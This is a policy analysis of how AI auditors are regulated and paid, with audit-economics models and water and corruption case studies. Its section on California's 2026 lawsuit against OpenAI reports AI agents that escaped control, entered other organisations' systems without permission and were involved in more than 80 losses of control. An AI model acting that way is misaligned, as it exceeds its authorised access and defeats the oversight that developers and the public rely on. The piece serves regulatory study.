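On 9 September 2026 Governor Newsom signed two laws regulating who may call themselves qualified AI auditors. Neither requires a developer to have an audit, as Mondaq points out.

From 1 January 2029, AB 1405 will require anyone who sells or conducts a covered AI audit in California to register with the state's Government Operations Agency. A covered audit is one that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. Auditors must describe their procedures and qualifications when they register, and keep their reports for at least ten years.

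The law also requires the auditor to be independent. An auditor can't take a job if a financial, business or employment interest would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity. It can't review its own earlier work, or assign anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the audited company during the previous 12 months.

These rules would stop a developer from hiring a firm that its chief executive partly owns. They are less useful against the influence a company gains by paying its auditor. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025), an analysis of an earlier draft of the bill, describes a ban on financial interests in the company "other than financial compensation for performing an audit". This exception is unavoidable if the company pays, but it leaves auditors with the hope of being hired again, which Gujarat's old system failed to control. The draft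 also barred auditors from taking a job with a company within a year of auditing it, which would have made it harder for the company to reward a friendly auditor later.

Under the final law, the agency can investigate complaints, strike an auditor off the register and refer the case to the Attorney General. But someone has to notice a bad audit first. Gujarat's regulator could also remove dishonest auditors, yet false reports were still common. Routine re-checks would give California a better chance of finding bad audits.

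SB 813 adds a voluntary credential, "independent verification organization", for auditors that show the agency they have expertise in assessing AI risks. A credentialed auditor must report every year on its methods, its governance and any funding sources relevant to its independence.

Developers have one legal reason to use such an organization. If someone sues over harm from an AI model, the company's audit under SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Under a 2025 version of the bill, courts would have presumed that a certified developer was not liable unless the other side proved otherwise. Dropping that presumption was wise, because companies gain more from finding a lenient certifier when a certificate gives them more legal protection.

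*Executive Order N-9-26* (California Governor's Office, 2026), which Newsom signed nine days after the laws, brought some of the work forward. The agency must publish the criteria for independent verification organizations by 1 May 2027 and set up the auditor registry by 1 December 2027. Unregistered auditors will still be able to do covered audits for more than a year after that date.

The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, told senators in 2025 that AI auditing lacked common standards, rules of professional conduct and enough resources, and it opposed AB 1405 partly for that reason. The objection about conduct is weak because the bill was meant to supply such rules. The shortage of resources is a more serious obstacle because registering auditors would not train them.

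### Having the state assign auditors

The executive order also directed the agency to study more demanding measures. One was to place verification organizations inside the offices of all large frontier developers. Another was to have these organizations check developers' frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments against standards that a verification organization considers adequate.

The choice of auditor matters even more if the auditor can decide which standards are adequate, because a developer that picks its auditor can then indirectly pick its own standard again.

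The resulting recommendations, published in November, would partly close this gap by having the state set the baseline. Companies would have to undergo independent testing and verification at every stage of training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Verifiers would give state regulators their unredacted findings, UA.News reports.

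The recommendations would also replace the voluntary credential with a licence that the state could revoke if an auditor lost its independence or technical competence. Under another recommendation, California would consider having officials assign evaluations to auditors instead of letting AI companies hire them. Of all the proposals, this comes closest to what the researchers did in Gujarat.

CalMatters reports that Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI laboratories, so that the laboratories will want to keep working with them. This is one person's account, and it does not show that METR has ever softened a finding. But it is more credible because METR staff have little to gain from admitting to such pressure.

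Saurous spoke about keeping the working relationship rather than about fees. An evaluator needs access to unreleased models and internal records, and a laboratory that dislikes a report can give less access next time. Paying auditors from a common pool would not remove that threat. Having officials assign the auditor would help if the company were also legally required to give that auditor access.

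In June 2026 Anthropic published a weaker proposal, a framework for regulation that would require developers to engage an independent evaluator, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). The evaluator could not have a financial interest in the developer. It would see an unredacted version of the developer's latest risk report and publish its own review, in which it could generally say what it liked apart from confidential details. This freedom to publish would help outsiders see whether an evaluator's reviews were suspiciously mild. But the developer would still choose the evaluator, so the evaluator would still face soft pressure to be lenient.

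If officials assign auditors, they could draw them at random or choose them freely. A random draw is hard to manipulate, but it might send a computer security specialist to judge a biological weapons test. If officials choose freely, companies may lobby them. A reasonable compromise would be for officials to list the auditors qualified for each kind of test, then draw one from that list at random.

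The November report also recommends a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay auditors. The money would go to CalCompute, a planned public computing service, so it would not make auditors less dependent on their clients. The state could also collect the audit fees in much the same way and pay auditors from a common pool.

### Should the auditor be a public official?

A government could avoid the hiring problem by using its own staff, as the EU's AI Office can. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, looked at how other industries make this choice. Their nine cases were:

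- the safety of civil aircraft
- radio-frequency devices
- cybersecurity at nuclear power plants
- cybersecurity at government contractors
- cybersecurity in the electricity grid
- large online platforms
- companies' annual reports
- financial securities
- medical software

Eight of the cases came from the United States, and the case on online platforms drew on the EU.

An audit involves developing a method, collecting evidence and judging it. In the cases studied, public bodies tended to do more of this work where the possible harm to outsiders was high, the risk was very uncertain, companies' claims were expensive to check and the information was very sensitive. They also did more where a few companies dominated the market, since there were fewer audits to do.

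In nuclear cybersecurity, public bodies help collect the evidence and judge it themselves, because an attack could be catastrophic and the details are secret. Radio devices are at the other extreme. There are far too many products for officials to test and the potential harm is relatively low, so private auditors collect and judge the evidence while the government checks the auditors.

The strongest reason for a public auditor is independence. A government inspector does not lose a client by giving a company a failing result. When a company hires its own auditor, the people a dangerous AI model might harm have no say in the choice. A public body's staff can also hold the security clearances needed to handle details of weapons or cyberattacks.

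The strongest reason for using private auditors is that they can supply enough specialists more easily than government can. They can hire experts quickly and move them between clients, while government budgets and hiring rules are often inflexible. This flexibility matters when testing methods change every few months.

Stein and colleagues recommend using both public bodies and private auditors for AI. Public bodies would take a direct part in the most sensitive model tests, especially those that require access to a model's inner workings. Private auditors, under public oversight, could review companies' governance and security and run tests that need only an ordinary user's access.

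Stein and colleagues also distinguish between private auditors that the company selects and those that a public authority appoints. Both want to be hired again, but the first kind can improve its chances by being lenient, while the second has to impress the authority. Stein and colleagues caution that many publicly appointed auditors still have conflicts of interest, for example because they also sell consulting services.

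The study describes who audits these industries but does not measure how well the audits work. Heavy public involvement in aviation, for instance, did not prevent the 737 MAX crashes. Some of the study's measures are also rough. It uses the length of technical standards, for example, to help judge how well an industry understands its risks. The pattern across the nine cases is a useful guide to what governments have found practical, but weaker evidence of what they should do.

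Public auditors can have conflicts of interest too. According to the executive order, California is home to 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies, so a state auditor's superiors might worry about driving them away. Replacing private auditors with officials would also not necessarily be enough. In Gujarat, the High Court had turned to private auditors after official inspections disappointed it. Private auditing worked better there when plants could not choose or pay their auditors and a separate team repeated some of the auditors' work.

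## When truthful reporting pays: audit rates, penalties and publicity

Independent auditors made false reports much rarer in Gujarat, but even honest auditors can't check everything. A town or company that breaks a standard often has to decide whether to report a violation that might otherwise never be found. Economists have modelled this decision, and the basic model can be worked through by hand.

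### Reporting a breach or concealing it

Suppose a town has broken a standard. It can report the breach and pay a fine *f*, or conceal it and risk an audit. If an audit happens with probability *p*, and the fine for a concealed breach is *F*, concealment costs the town *pF* on average. The town therefore reports truthfully only if:

*f* ≤ *pF*

The town must also decide whether to comply. If it would report any breach, breaking the standard costs it *f*, so it complies only if compliance costs no more than *f*. This model simplifies those in Malik's *Self-Reporting and the Design of Policies for Regulating Stochastic Pollution* (1993) and Kaplow and Shavell's *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994).

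If the chance of being caught, *p*, is 10 per cent and the penalty for concealing a violation, *F*, is $1 million, concealment costs $100,000 on average. The fine for a reported violation, *f*, can therefore be at most $100,000 if towns are to report truthfully. At that fine, a town that could comply for $60,000 will do so, while one that would have to spend $150,000 will break the standard, report it and pay the fine.

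Doubling *f* to $200,000 would not make the second town comply. The town would conceal its breach instead of reporting it, because concealment would still cost only $100,000 on average. To make the town comply, the regulator would have to raise *pF* above $150,000, for example by auditing 16 per cent of towns instead of 10, and raise *f* to match.

Self-reporting doesn't deter more breaches in this model, but it saves work. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 towns break the standard. Without self-reporting, a regulator that audits 10 per cent of towns carries out 100 audits, finds about 20 breaches and collects about $20 million. With *f* at $100,000, all 200 towns report and pay the same total. The regulator then needs only 80 audits to cover 10 per cent of the other towns, and it knows about every breach instead of a tenth of them.

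Malik points out that although the regulator audits less often, it has to punish more often. In this example, it collects 200 fines instead of 20. If each fine leads to a long legal dispute, the extra work could cost more than the regulator saved by doing 20 fewer audits.

The 80 remaining audits would also find nothing, because every town with a breach has already reported it. A finance ministry looking for savings might well conclude that they waste money. If it cut them to 40, *p* would fall to 5 per cent, concealment would cost $50,000 on average, and towns would stop reporting.

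### What the model leaves out

In the model, an audit detects every breach. If auditors miss half of them, a town that conceals a breach has only a 5 per cent chance of paying the $1 million, and *f* can be at most $50,000. A regulator that doesn't know how many breaches its auditors miss will probably set *f* too high.

It also assumes that bodies care only about expected fines. Some are more cautious and would rather pay $150,000 for certain than face a one-in-ten chance of losing $1 million. Others couldn't pay a large fine. If a small supplier would go bankrupt after losing $300,000, a fine of $1 million is no worse for it than a fine of $300,000, so *f* can be at most $30,000.

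Publicity makes a bigger difference. Suppose news of the breach would do $200,000 of damage to the town's reputation, however it came out. Reporting now costs *f* plus $200,000, while concealment costs 10 per cent of $1.2 million, or $120,000, so the town will conceal the breach even if the regulator charges nothing for reporting it.

However, people usually think worse of a body that lied. If being caught in a cover-up would do $2 million of damage, concealment costs on average 10 per cent of $3 million, or $300,000, and the town will again report as long as *f* is no more than $100,000. With a 10 per cent audit rate, publicity therefore encourages honesty only if a cover-up does more than ten times as much damage as a confession. A regulator can widen that gap by listing reported breaches in a plain annual table and issuing press releases only for concealed ones.

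### Auditing past offenders more often

Winston Harrington's *Enforcement Leverage When Penalties Are Restricted* (1988) tried to explain why many American firms seemed to obey pollution rules even though inspectors visited rarely and fines were small. Harrington showed that a regulator could get more compliance from the same number of inspections by dividing firms into two groups and inspecting past offenders more often.

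Suppose compliance costs each of 1,000 towns $30,000 a year, the law caps the fine at $100,000, and the regulator can afford 100 audits. If every town has the same 10 per cent chance of being audited, the average fine for breaking the standard is $10,000, so no town complies.

The regulator could instead keep a list of 100 towns that it has caught. It uses 50 audits on the list and 50 on the other 900 towns. A listed town has a 50 per cent chance of an audit, so breaking the standard would cost it $50,000 on average, and it complies. The regulator removes a listed town when an audit finds it in compliance, so about 50 towns leave the list each year, and 50 newly caught towns replace them.

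The same 100 audits now keep 100 towns in compliance instead of none. But the other 900 towns still break the standard, so targeting is a poor substitute for an adequate fine or more auditors. The regulator should also be careful about who goes on the list, because extra audits for towns that report their own breaches would discourage honest reporting.

With so few frontier AI developers to audit, a regulator could vary the depth of its audits instead of their frequency. A company caught in a false report might have to pay for a long examination of its training and test logs, while its competitors got a shorter one.

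### What a fine means to an AI company

SB 53 allows a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. According to the law firm Steptoe, violations include failing to publish a safety framework or to report a critical safety incident. A company at the law's threshold of $500 million in annual revenue takes in $1 million in less than 18 hours, and one with $10 billion does so in under an hour.

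Suppose a company at the threshold is about to release a model and discovers that it skipped a test promised in its framework. Running the test would delay the release by a week and cost $2 million in sales. The maximum fine for one violation is $1 million, so if the chance of detection is 10 per cent, releasing the model anyway costs at most $100,000 in expected fines. Even if detection were certain, the fine alone would not persuade the company to wait. Several violations could add up to more, but the law doesn't explain how to count them. If a company uses an untested model for 30 days, it may have committed one violation or 30.

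The incentives are better for reporting incidents. SB 53 penalises a large developer for failing to report a critical safety incident, not for having one, so *f* is zero unless the incident also involved a breach of the law. The state keeps the reports confidential, which limits the embarrassment of reporting honestly. This secrecy has drawbacks for the public, but in this model it makes truthful reporting more attractive.

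New York's RAISE Act, as amended, allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have allowed up to $10 million and $30 million. The European Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can impose these fines for supplying misleading information as well as for breaking the substantive rules.

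| Company's annual revenue | California, per violation | New York, first and later violations | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | €15 million |
| $10 billion | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $300 million |
| $50 billion | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1.5 billion |

For the company with $10 billion in revenue, a 10 per cent chance of the European maximum fine has an expected cost of $30 million, which could easily outweigh the cost of a week's delay. But regulators rarely impose the maximum. A separate European law on online platforms allows fines of up to 6 per cent of turnover, and the Commission's first fine under it, against X in December 2025, was €120 million.

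Illinois's annual audits affect *p*, the other half of the model. From 2028 every large developer will expect an outsider to check its framework each year, so *p* could approach 100 per cent for the breaches that such an audit can detect. But even with an audit rate of 100 per cent, the expected cost of a $1 million fine cannot exceed $1 million.

Supporters of the California, New York and Illinois laws rely more on disclosure than on fines. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the three laws, calls mandated transparency the right starting point. But relying on disclosure makes heavy penalties for concealment more necessary.

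### When residents pay the fine

A fine works differently on a town, because the people who made the decision don't pay it. If a regulator fines a town of 10,000 households $1 million for bad water, the residents who have been drinking that water also lose $100 per household through higher bills or poorer services. The town may also have less money to repair the treatment works, so the fine could prolong the problem.

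One alternative is to punish the individual who lied. In May 2000 *E. coli* contaminated the water supply of Walkerton, a small town in Ontario, killing seven people and making more than 2,000 ill. Stan Koebel, who managed the waterworks, had let staff enter false chlorine readings for years, and he concealed bad laboratory results from health officials during the outbreak. A court later sentenced him to a year in jail. Personal liability puts the penalty on the person who can prevent the lie, but it may make it harder for small towns to hire a manager.

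Central governments can also attach conditions to grants, as India did when it required cities to publish their service levels. Or they can publish scores themselves, as South Africa does with Blue Drop. Withholding a grant has some of the same problems as a fine, since residents lose the money. Grant conditions work better as a reward for measuring and publishing than as a punishment for bad results, because a town that admits its water is poor still keeps the money.

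A more drastic measure is to take the service away from local officials. In 2022, after the water system in Jackson, Mississippi, repeatedly failed, a federal court appointed an outside manager to run it, and Congress provided $600 million for repairs. A fine would have kept the city's officials in charge and left the city with less money.

The threat of intervention can also discourage honest reporting. A mayor who expects to lose control of the waterworks after reporting serious contamination has a strong reason to hide it. A central authority can reduce this problem if it offers engineers and money to towns that report early, and takes over only where officials conceal a danger or refuse to act on it.

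### Audited roads in Indonesia

The model predicts that bodies will behave better if they expect an audit. Benjamin Olken tested this in *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), using about 600 Indonesian villages that were each building a road with government money. The government normally audited about 4 per cent of such projects. Before construction began, officials told a randomly chosen group of villages that auditors would certainly come.

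Village officials could steal by reporting more materials than they used, so their accounts were a poor measure of theft. Olken's engineers dug samples out of the finished roads to estimate the amount of rock, sand and gravel used. The team also surveyed local prices and wages, calculated what each road should have cost and compared this with what the village claimed to have spent.

In villages without a guaranteed audit, about 28 per cent of reported road spending was missing. A guaranteed audit reduced this to about 19 per cent. Inviting more villagers to meetings where officials accounted for the money had little effect on average.

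Raising the probability of an audit, *p*, from 4 to 100 per cent reduced missing spending by only about a third. The most likely explanation is that officials expected auditors to miss much of the theft or be unable to prove it. Auditors mostly found procedural faults, which rarely led to prosecution. Officials also adapted, as more of their relatives got jobs on the audited projects.

### Random audits of Brazilian mayors

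In 2003 Brazil's federal government began choosing municipalities by public lottery and auditing how they had spent federal money. It published the findings and sent them to prosecutors. Some municipalities were drawn more than once, and Avis, Ferraz and Finan used these repeat audits in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (2018) to study how an audit affected later behaviour.

One study compared municipalities that had been audited before with others being audited for the first time. A lottery chose which municipalities to audit, so the two groups should otherwise have been similar. A past audit reduced later corruption by 8 per cent and made later legal action, such as a police investigation or a conviction, 20 per cent more likely.

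This effect is much smaller than the one in Indonesia, where audits reduced missing spending by about 30 per cent, but the two studies measured different things. The Indonesian officials knew that auditors were about to come, while the Brazilian mayors had seen an earlier audit and faced only a modest chance of another.

Avis and colleagues attributed most of the reduction in corruption to a greater fear of punishment outside elections, mainly legal action, and less of it to fear of losing votes. This explanation relies on a model of how mayors make decisions, so it is less certain than the 8 per cent figure.

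Voters did respond to the audits, though. In *Exposing Corrupt Politicians* (2008), Ferraz and Finan compared mayors whose audit results came out before the 2004 elections with equally corrupt mayors whose results came out afterwards. Among mayors with two violations, publication before the election reduced the chance of re-election by about 7 percentage points. The effect was larger where a local radio station could spread the news. An audit report on a government website is unlikely to change many votes unless voters hear about it.

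### Water reports in the post

American water suppliers have had to give their customers an annual report on water quality since the late 1990s. Those serving at least 10,000 people must send it directly, while smaller ones can often publish it in a newspaper or tell customers it is available. Bennear and Olmstead used this difference in *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"* (2008), a study of 517 Massachusetts suppliers from 1990 to 2003.

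The duty to mail reports reduced total violations at the larger suppliers by an estimated 30 to 44 per cent, and the more serious health violations by 40 to 57 per cent. Customers could hardly switch suppliers, so the pressure on managers presumably came from complaints, local newspapers and elected officials who didn't want to explain violations to residents.

These effects are large for the cost of postage, but the study relied on the suppliers' own tests to count violations. The same researchers, with Katrina Jessoe, later found that some Massachusetts suppliers avoided violations by taking extra samples after bad results. Some of the improvement in the 2008 study may therefore have come from extra sampling rather than cleaner water. Extra sampling could not explain a fall in every kind of violation, but a study based on independent tests would be more convincing.

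The reports probably worked as well as they did because suppliers could not easily choose what to disclose. The rules specified what to test, and the results went to the state. An AI developer has more freedom over what it measures and publishes, so the threat of bad publicity gives it a stronger reason to investigate less or record less. Publicity is most useful when the regulated organization doesn't control the only copy of the record.

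### California's case against OpenAI

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, filed the first state lawsuit over the 2026 AI cyberattacks on 16 November, without waiting for a fine under SB 53. He had announced a formal investigation of the attack on Hugging Face in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). His office's announcement of the lawsuit, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

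The first of the state's two claims is under the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. According to IBTimes UK, California alleges that OpenAI made misleading statements about the safety of its development and testing, and let its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. If, as the state alleges, OpenAI assured the public that it tested models under strict control but ignored signs that agents were escaping, its published account is evidence against it.

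The second claim is public nuisance, which covers conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* describes the alleged harm as disrupting local organisations and services and so interfering with Californians' use of their property. The state argues that this potential harm outweighs the social value of unsafe testing.

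The cover page of the California Attorney General's complaint cites the unfair competition and nuisance statutes, but not SB 53. One likely reason is that the state had already said the Hugging Face attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026) in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. That decision concerned only the duty to report incidents, and a large developer can still break SB 53 by ignoring its own framework or making misleading statements about catastrophic risk. By early December, however, no fine or lawsuit under SB 53 had become public.

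California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of the two named defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If a court counted one violation by each defendant for each of 80 incidents, the total would be $400,000, which is less than SB 53 allows for a single violation.

But courts can count violations in other ways. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The penalty was only $1,250 per violation, but the court counted roughly 240,000 of them, including individual copies of printed marketing materials. It removed the penalties for sales conversations because the state had no evidence of what the sales staff had said. If a court took the same approach to OpenAI's statements about safety, the old consumer law could cost the company far more than the new AI law.

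The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct and return any money or property it acquired through unfair competition. It is asking the court to order the company to develop and test its models safely. Such an order could matter more than the money, because OpenAI could not choose to pay penalties instead of testing safely while the order was in force. But a judge would have to define safe testing, which SB 53 leaves to developers.

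OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said the company had strengthened its safeguards since July and would continue to engage with the Attorney General's office. Reuters notes that in September OpenAI had also published a framework for disclosing incidents and promised to err on the side of transparency.

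The complaint about being singled out has some force. Other companies have also disclosed escapes by their agents, and the Attorney General has used OpenAI's own count of more than 80 losses of control to argue that the problem is widespread. If the company that reveals the most gets sued first, its competitors may decide to reveal less. In the model, California would have increased the penalty for honest reporting without making dishonest reports more likely to be caught.

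But OpenAI gave the state that count only after the subpoena, and Hugging Face, not OpenAI, discovered the attack. Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* that the state also accuses the company of obstructing its investigation. If the accusation is true, a heavier penalty would encourage other companies to be honest. California could make the distinction clearer by promising lower penalties to companies that come forward before anyone asks, much as the EPA did for polluters.

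The chance of a penalty also depends on whether the state wants to bring a case. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* cites a report that California attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that this helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. The state's Attorney General still sued OpenAI. Attorneys general in other states, some with much less to lose, say they are investigating the company too.

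In early December 2026 the case was still at an early stage, with no ruling on either claim.

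## Money and expertise: why monitoring falls short

To win its case against OpenAI, California will need specialists who can interpret the company's test logs, as well as lawyers. A hiring budget is little use if few people have the skills, and skilled people can do little without computers to run tests on. Similarly, a town may have money for laboratory tests but nobody who knows where to take the samples, or a good chemist but no money for tests.

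A shortage of money or expertise can affect the body that reports, its auditors or the authority that acts on their findings. Suppose a contaminated water supply is repaired only if the town detects the problem, an auditor confirms it and the authority orders the work. If each step succeeds 80 per cent of the time, about 51 per cent of contaminated supplies are repaired (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). If the authority then loses most of its engineers and can act on only 10 per cent of the cases it receives, the share falls to about 6 per cent. Even perfect testing and auditing would raise it only to 10 per cent.

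### Towns without engineers

South African local government had about 20 civil engineering professionals for every 100,000 people in 1994 but only 3 in 2005, according to *Numbers and Needs in Local Government* (2007) by the civil engineer Allyson Lawless. About a third of local municipalities had no civil engineer, technologist or technician. These figures are old, but if the shortage lasted, it would help explain why, by 2023, half of the municipalities with critical wastewater systems had not produced and carried out a plan to improve them.

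A treatment works also needs process controllers, the operators who adjust the chlorine and other treatment. South African rules require them to register, and larger or more complex works need better qualified ones. A municipality without such staff can still pay a laboratory to test its water, but it may not know what to change when the results are bad.

A municipality can stop paying for laboratory tests more easily than for the electricity that runs its pumps, because water still comes out of the taps without testing. Fourteen South African water authorities supplied no test results for the 2023 Blue Drop audit. Some may have lacked money, others may have lacked staff, and a few may not have wanted to know the results.

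More money doesn't always fix a shortage of skills. South African municipalities have spent more than a billion rand a year on consultants to help with their financial reports, and the Auditor-General has complained that the consultants often do work that municipal finance staff are paid to do. When the consultants leave, the municipality is no better able to prepare the next report.

Indian cities have many empty posts too. The national auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General, examined urban local governments in 18 states and found that about 37 per cent of their approved posts were vacant. A city with this many vacancies could use a grant to buy water meters and still have nobody to read them.

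In the United States, monitoring is difficult partly because most water systems are small. More than 80 per cent of the country's roughly 50,000 community water systems serve 3,300 people or fewer. If a set of tests costs $10,000 a year, a town of 100 households pays $100 per household, while a city of 100,000 households pays 10 cents. Remote towns also pay more because a laboratory must start a coliform test within 30 hours after the operator collects the sample. That operator may work part-time or look after several towns.

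State drinking-water programmes are supposed to help these suppliers as well as police them. The main federal grant for the programmes stayed at roughly $100 million a year throughout the 2010s, while prices and the number of rules rose. In 2013 the Association of State Drinking Water Administrators estimated that states were $240 million a year short of what they needed for even a minimal programme. The association represents the people who would receive the money, so its estimate may be too high. But it is consistent with the GAO survey in which officials blamed inadequate training and staffing for states' failure to report some violations.

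### The under-monitoring trap

A town that rarely tests its water will rarely find anything wrong with it. Suppose that 3 per cent of all the samples someone could take from a town's taps would be contaminated. The chance that the town records at least one contaminated sample in a year depends on how many it takes:

| Samples a year | Chance of recording any contamination |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 17 per cent |
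| 12 | 31 per cent |
| 52 | 79 per cent |
| 720 | Almost 100 per cent |

American rules normally require 12 coliform samples a year from a supplier with up to 1,000 customers, and 720 from one with about 55,000. This is reasonable, because a small network has fewer places to check and fewer people to harm. But a small town with the same contamination as a city will usually have a cleaner record, and if the town is poor and skips half its tests, its record will look even cleaner.

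If the central authority sends engineers and money to the places with the most recorded failures, it will overlook some of the towns that most need help. The EPA's scoring system for water suppliers worked this way, so it overlooked the Vermont supplier whose violations were missing from the federal database.

American records show some signs of the trap. In *Threats on Tap* (2017), the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, reported that water systems serving fewer than 500 people accounted for nearly 70 per cent of all violations in 2015, but only a little over half of the health-based ones. These systems make up roughly half of all water systems, so their share of health-based violations looks about average. Their much larger share of other violations, which include skipped and late tests, suggests that some health-based violations went unrecorded.

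Allaire, Wu and Lall (2018) studied 17,900 American water systems in *National Trends in Drinking Water Quality Violations* and found that recorded health-based violations were more common in rural areas than in cities, especially in poor rural areas. If small suppliers also fail to detect more of their violations, the true gap is probably wider than the recorded one.

An authority can reduce the problem by counting a missing test as a failure, but then it may punish a town for being poor. It would be fairer to pay for the tests first and penalise towns that still don't do them. The authority could also take its own samples in a few dozen randomly chosen towns each year, regardless of their records, to estimate how much contamination goes undetected in the other towns.

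An AI developer that monitors its agents poorly may also appear safer, because it will discover fewer escapes. OpenAI's count of more than 80 losses of control could be partly due to better monitoring than some of its competitors have. Unlike a small town, a large developer can afford good monitoring, so a regulator has less reason to be lenient about gaps in it.

### England's late audits

English councils generally had the staff to write accounts, but the country ran short of people to audit them. Public Sector Audit Appointments (PSAA), the company that appoints auditors for nearly all English councils, police forces and fire authorities, publishes the share of audits finished on time:

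| Financial year | Deadline | Share of audits finished on time |
|---|---|---|
| 2017–18 | 31 July 2018 | 87 per cent |
| 2018–19 | 31 July 2019 | 57 per cent |
| 2019–20 | 30 November 2020 | 45 per cent |
| 2020–21 | 30 September 2021 | 9 per cent |
| 2021–22 | 30 November 2022 | 12 per cent |
| 2022–23 | 30 September 2023 | 1 per cent |

In the last of these years, auditors finished 5 of 467 audits on time. More than 900 audits were then late, including those from earlier years. These audits covered accounts, not water quality or other services, but they show how quickly an established system can fail when it has too few auditors.

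The causes had built up over several years, as auditors had to do more work in less time and for less money. Fees fell repeatedly after the government decided to abolish the Audit Commission, including a 23 per cent cut for 2018–19. The government had also brought the deadline forward by two months, to the end of July. After the construction company Carillion collapsed in 2018, the regulator of audit firms demanded more thorough work, especially on the value of property and pensions.

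Many council auditors left for better-paid work on companies' accounts. Only about a hundred people in the country were qualified to sign off a council's audit, and they worked for a handful of firms. Some councils also produced poor accounts, which took longer to check. When PSAA negotiated new contracts to start with the 2023–24 accounts, it told councils to expect fees to rise by about 150 per cent. The extra money could keep experienced auditors from leaving, but training new ones takes years.

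Several councils, including Thurrock and Woking, got into severe financial trouble during these years. Timely audits would have given councillors and ministers another chance to notice the problems, but might not have prevented them, since earlier audits had also missed risky investments.

In 2024 the government set legal deadlines to clear the backlog of council audits. Auditors had to finish all accounts up to 2022–23 by 13 December 2024 and those for 2023–24 by 28 February 2025. If they didn't have time for a proper audit, they had to issue a "disclaimed" opinion, meaning they could not say whether the accounts were right. The deadlines cleared most of the backlog, but hundreds of the opinions were disclaimed, so those councils met the deadline without anyone fully checking their accounts.

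The government probably had little choice, because auditors who spent years on old accounts would have fallen further behind with new ones. But the disclaimers make later audits harder, because an auditor can't tell how much a council's reserves changed during a year without a reliable figure for the start of that year.

The shortage affected central government as well. The National Audit Office refused to give an opinion on the combined accounts of the British public sector for 2022–23, mainly because only 43 of 426 English local authorities had supplied reliable, audited figures.

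In December 2024 the government announced a new Local Audit Office, which would appoint auditors, write their code of practice and oversee the quality of their work. Different organisations had shared these jobs since the Audit Commission closed, and none was responsible for making sure England had enough auditors. The office could also employ its own public auditors, which would be useful where private firms don't want the work, though it would have to recruit from the same small group of people.

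Illinois could run into a similar problem when its AI audits begin in 2028. The audits should be affordable. If a dozen developers each bought the cheapest one described by Brundage and colleagues, they would spend between $3.6 million and $7.2 million in total. It will be harder to find enough people who can test a frontier model and don't depend on the company that built it. If Illinois has too few of them, it would do better to publish which parts of each audit are unfinished than to accept a shallow audit as complete.

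### What the AI regulators have

The authorities that oversee frontier AI differ greatly in size and legal power. The table covers the main ones as of late 2026.

| Body | Money | Staff | Main role |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Part of the European Commission's budget | More than 125 in 2025, in all its areas of work | Enforces the AI Act; can demand access to models |
| UK AI Security Institute | About $80 million a year | More than 100 technical staff | Tests models by agreement with developers |
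| US federal centre (CAISSI) | $10 million a year | Not reported | Tests models by agreement with developers |
| California Office of Emergency Services | Not reported separately for AI | Not reported separately for AI | Receives reports under SB 53 |
| New York's RAISE Act office (DIGIT) | $10.4 million reported for the Act | First full-time hire in September 2026; final size not announced | Registers developers and receives their reports |
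| New York's ASSET unit | Not reported | A leader; hiring under way in November 2026 | Investigates and sues under the RAISE Act and other laws |

The EU's AI Office has the strongest powers, but its staff also promote AI research and the use of AI by businesses, and only some of them work on the most capable models. In 2025 the Commission sought outside contractors, for about €9 million, to help it assess risks such as biological weapons and loss of control.

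Britain's institute is much better staffed for testing. According to DSIT, its parent department, it has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models and has access agreements with the major developers. But it has no legal power to make a developer cooperate or to stop a release.

The American federal centre was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until the Trump administration renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It gets about an eighth of the funding of its British counterpart, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). By November 2026 it had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research.

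A lack of money doesn't seem to explain the silence. The June *CAISI Letter* (2026) from Senator Budd's office refers to reports that the centre had been told to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, as CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reports. A White House official blamed problems coordinating with the Commerce Department, where the centre is based. The move might bring the centre more influence and funding, but critics of the move worry that politicians could alter or tone down the centre's findings. Either way, customers and state regulators can't use test results that stay inside the government.

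California's Office of Emergency Services has hired at least one specialist, who helped write the Carnegie Endowment's report on SB 53. In that report, Singer, Bateman and colleagues say the state will need to strengthen its ability to evaluate AI systems.

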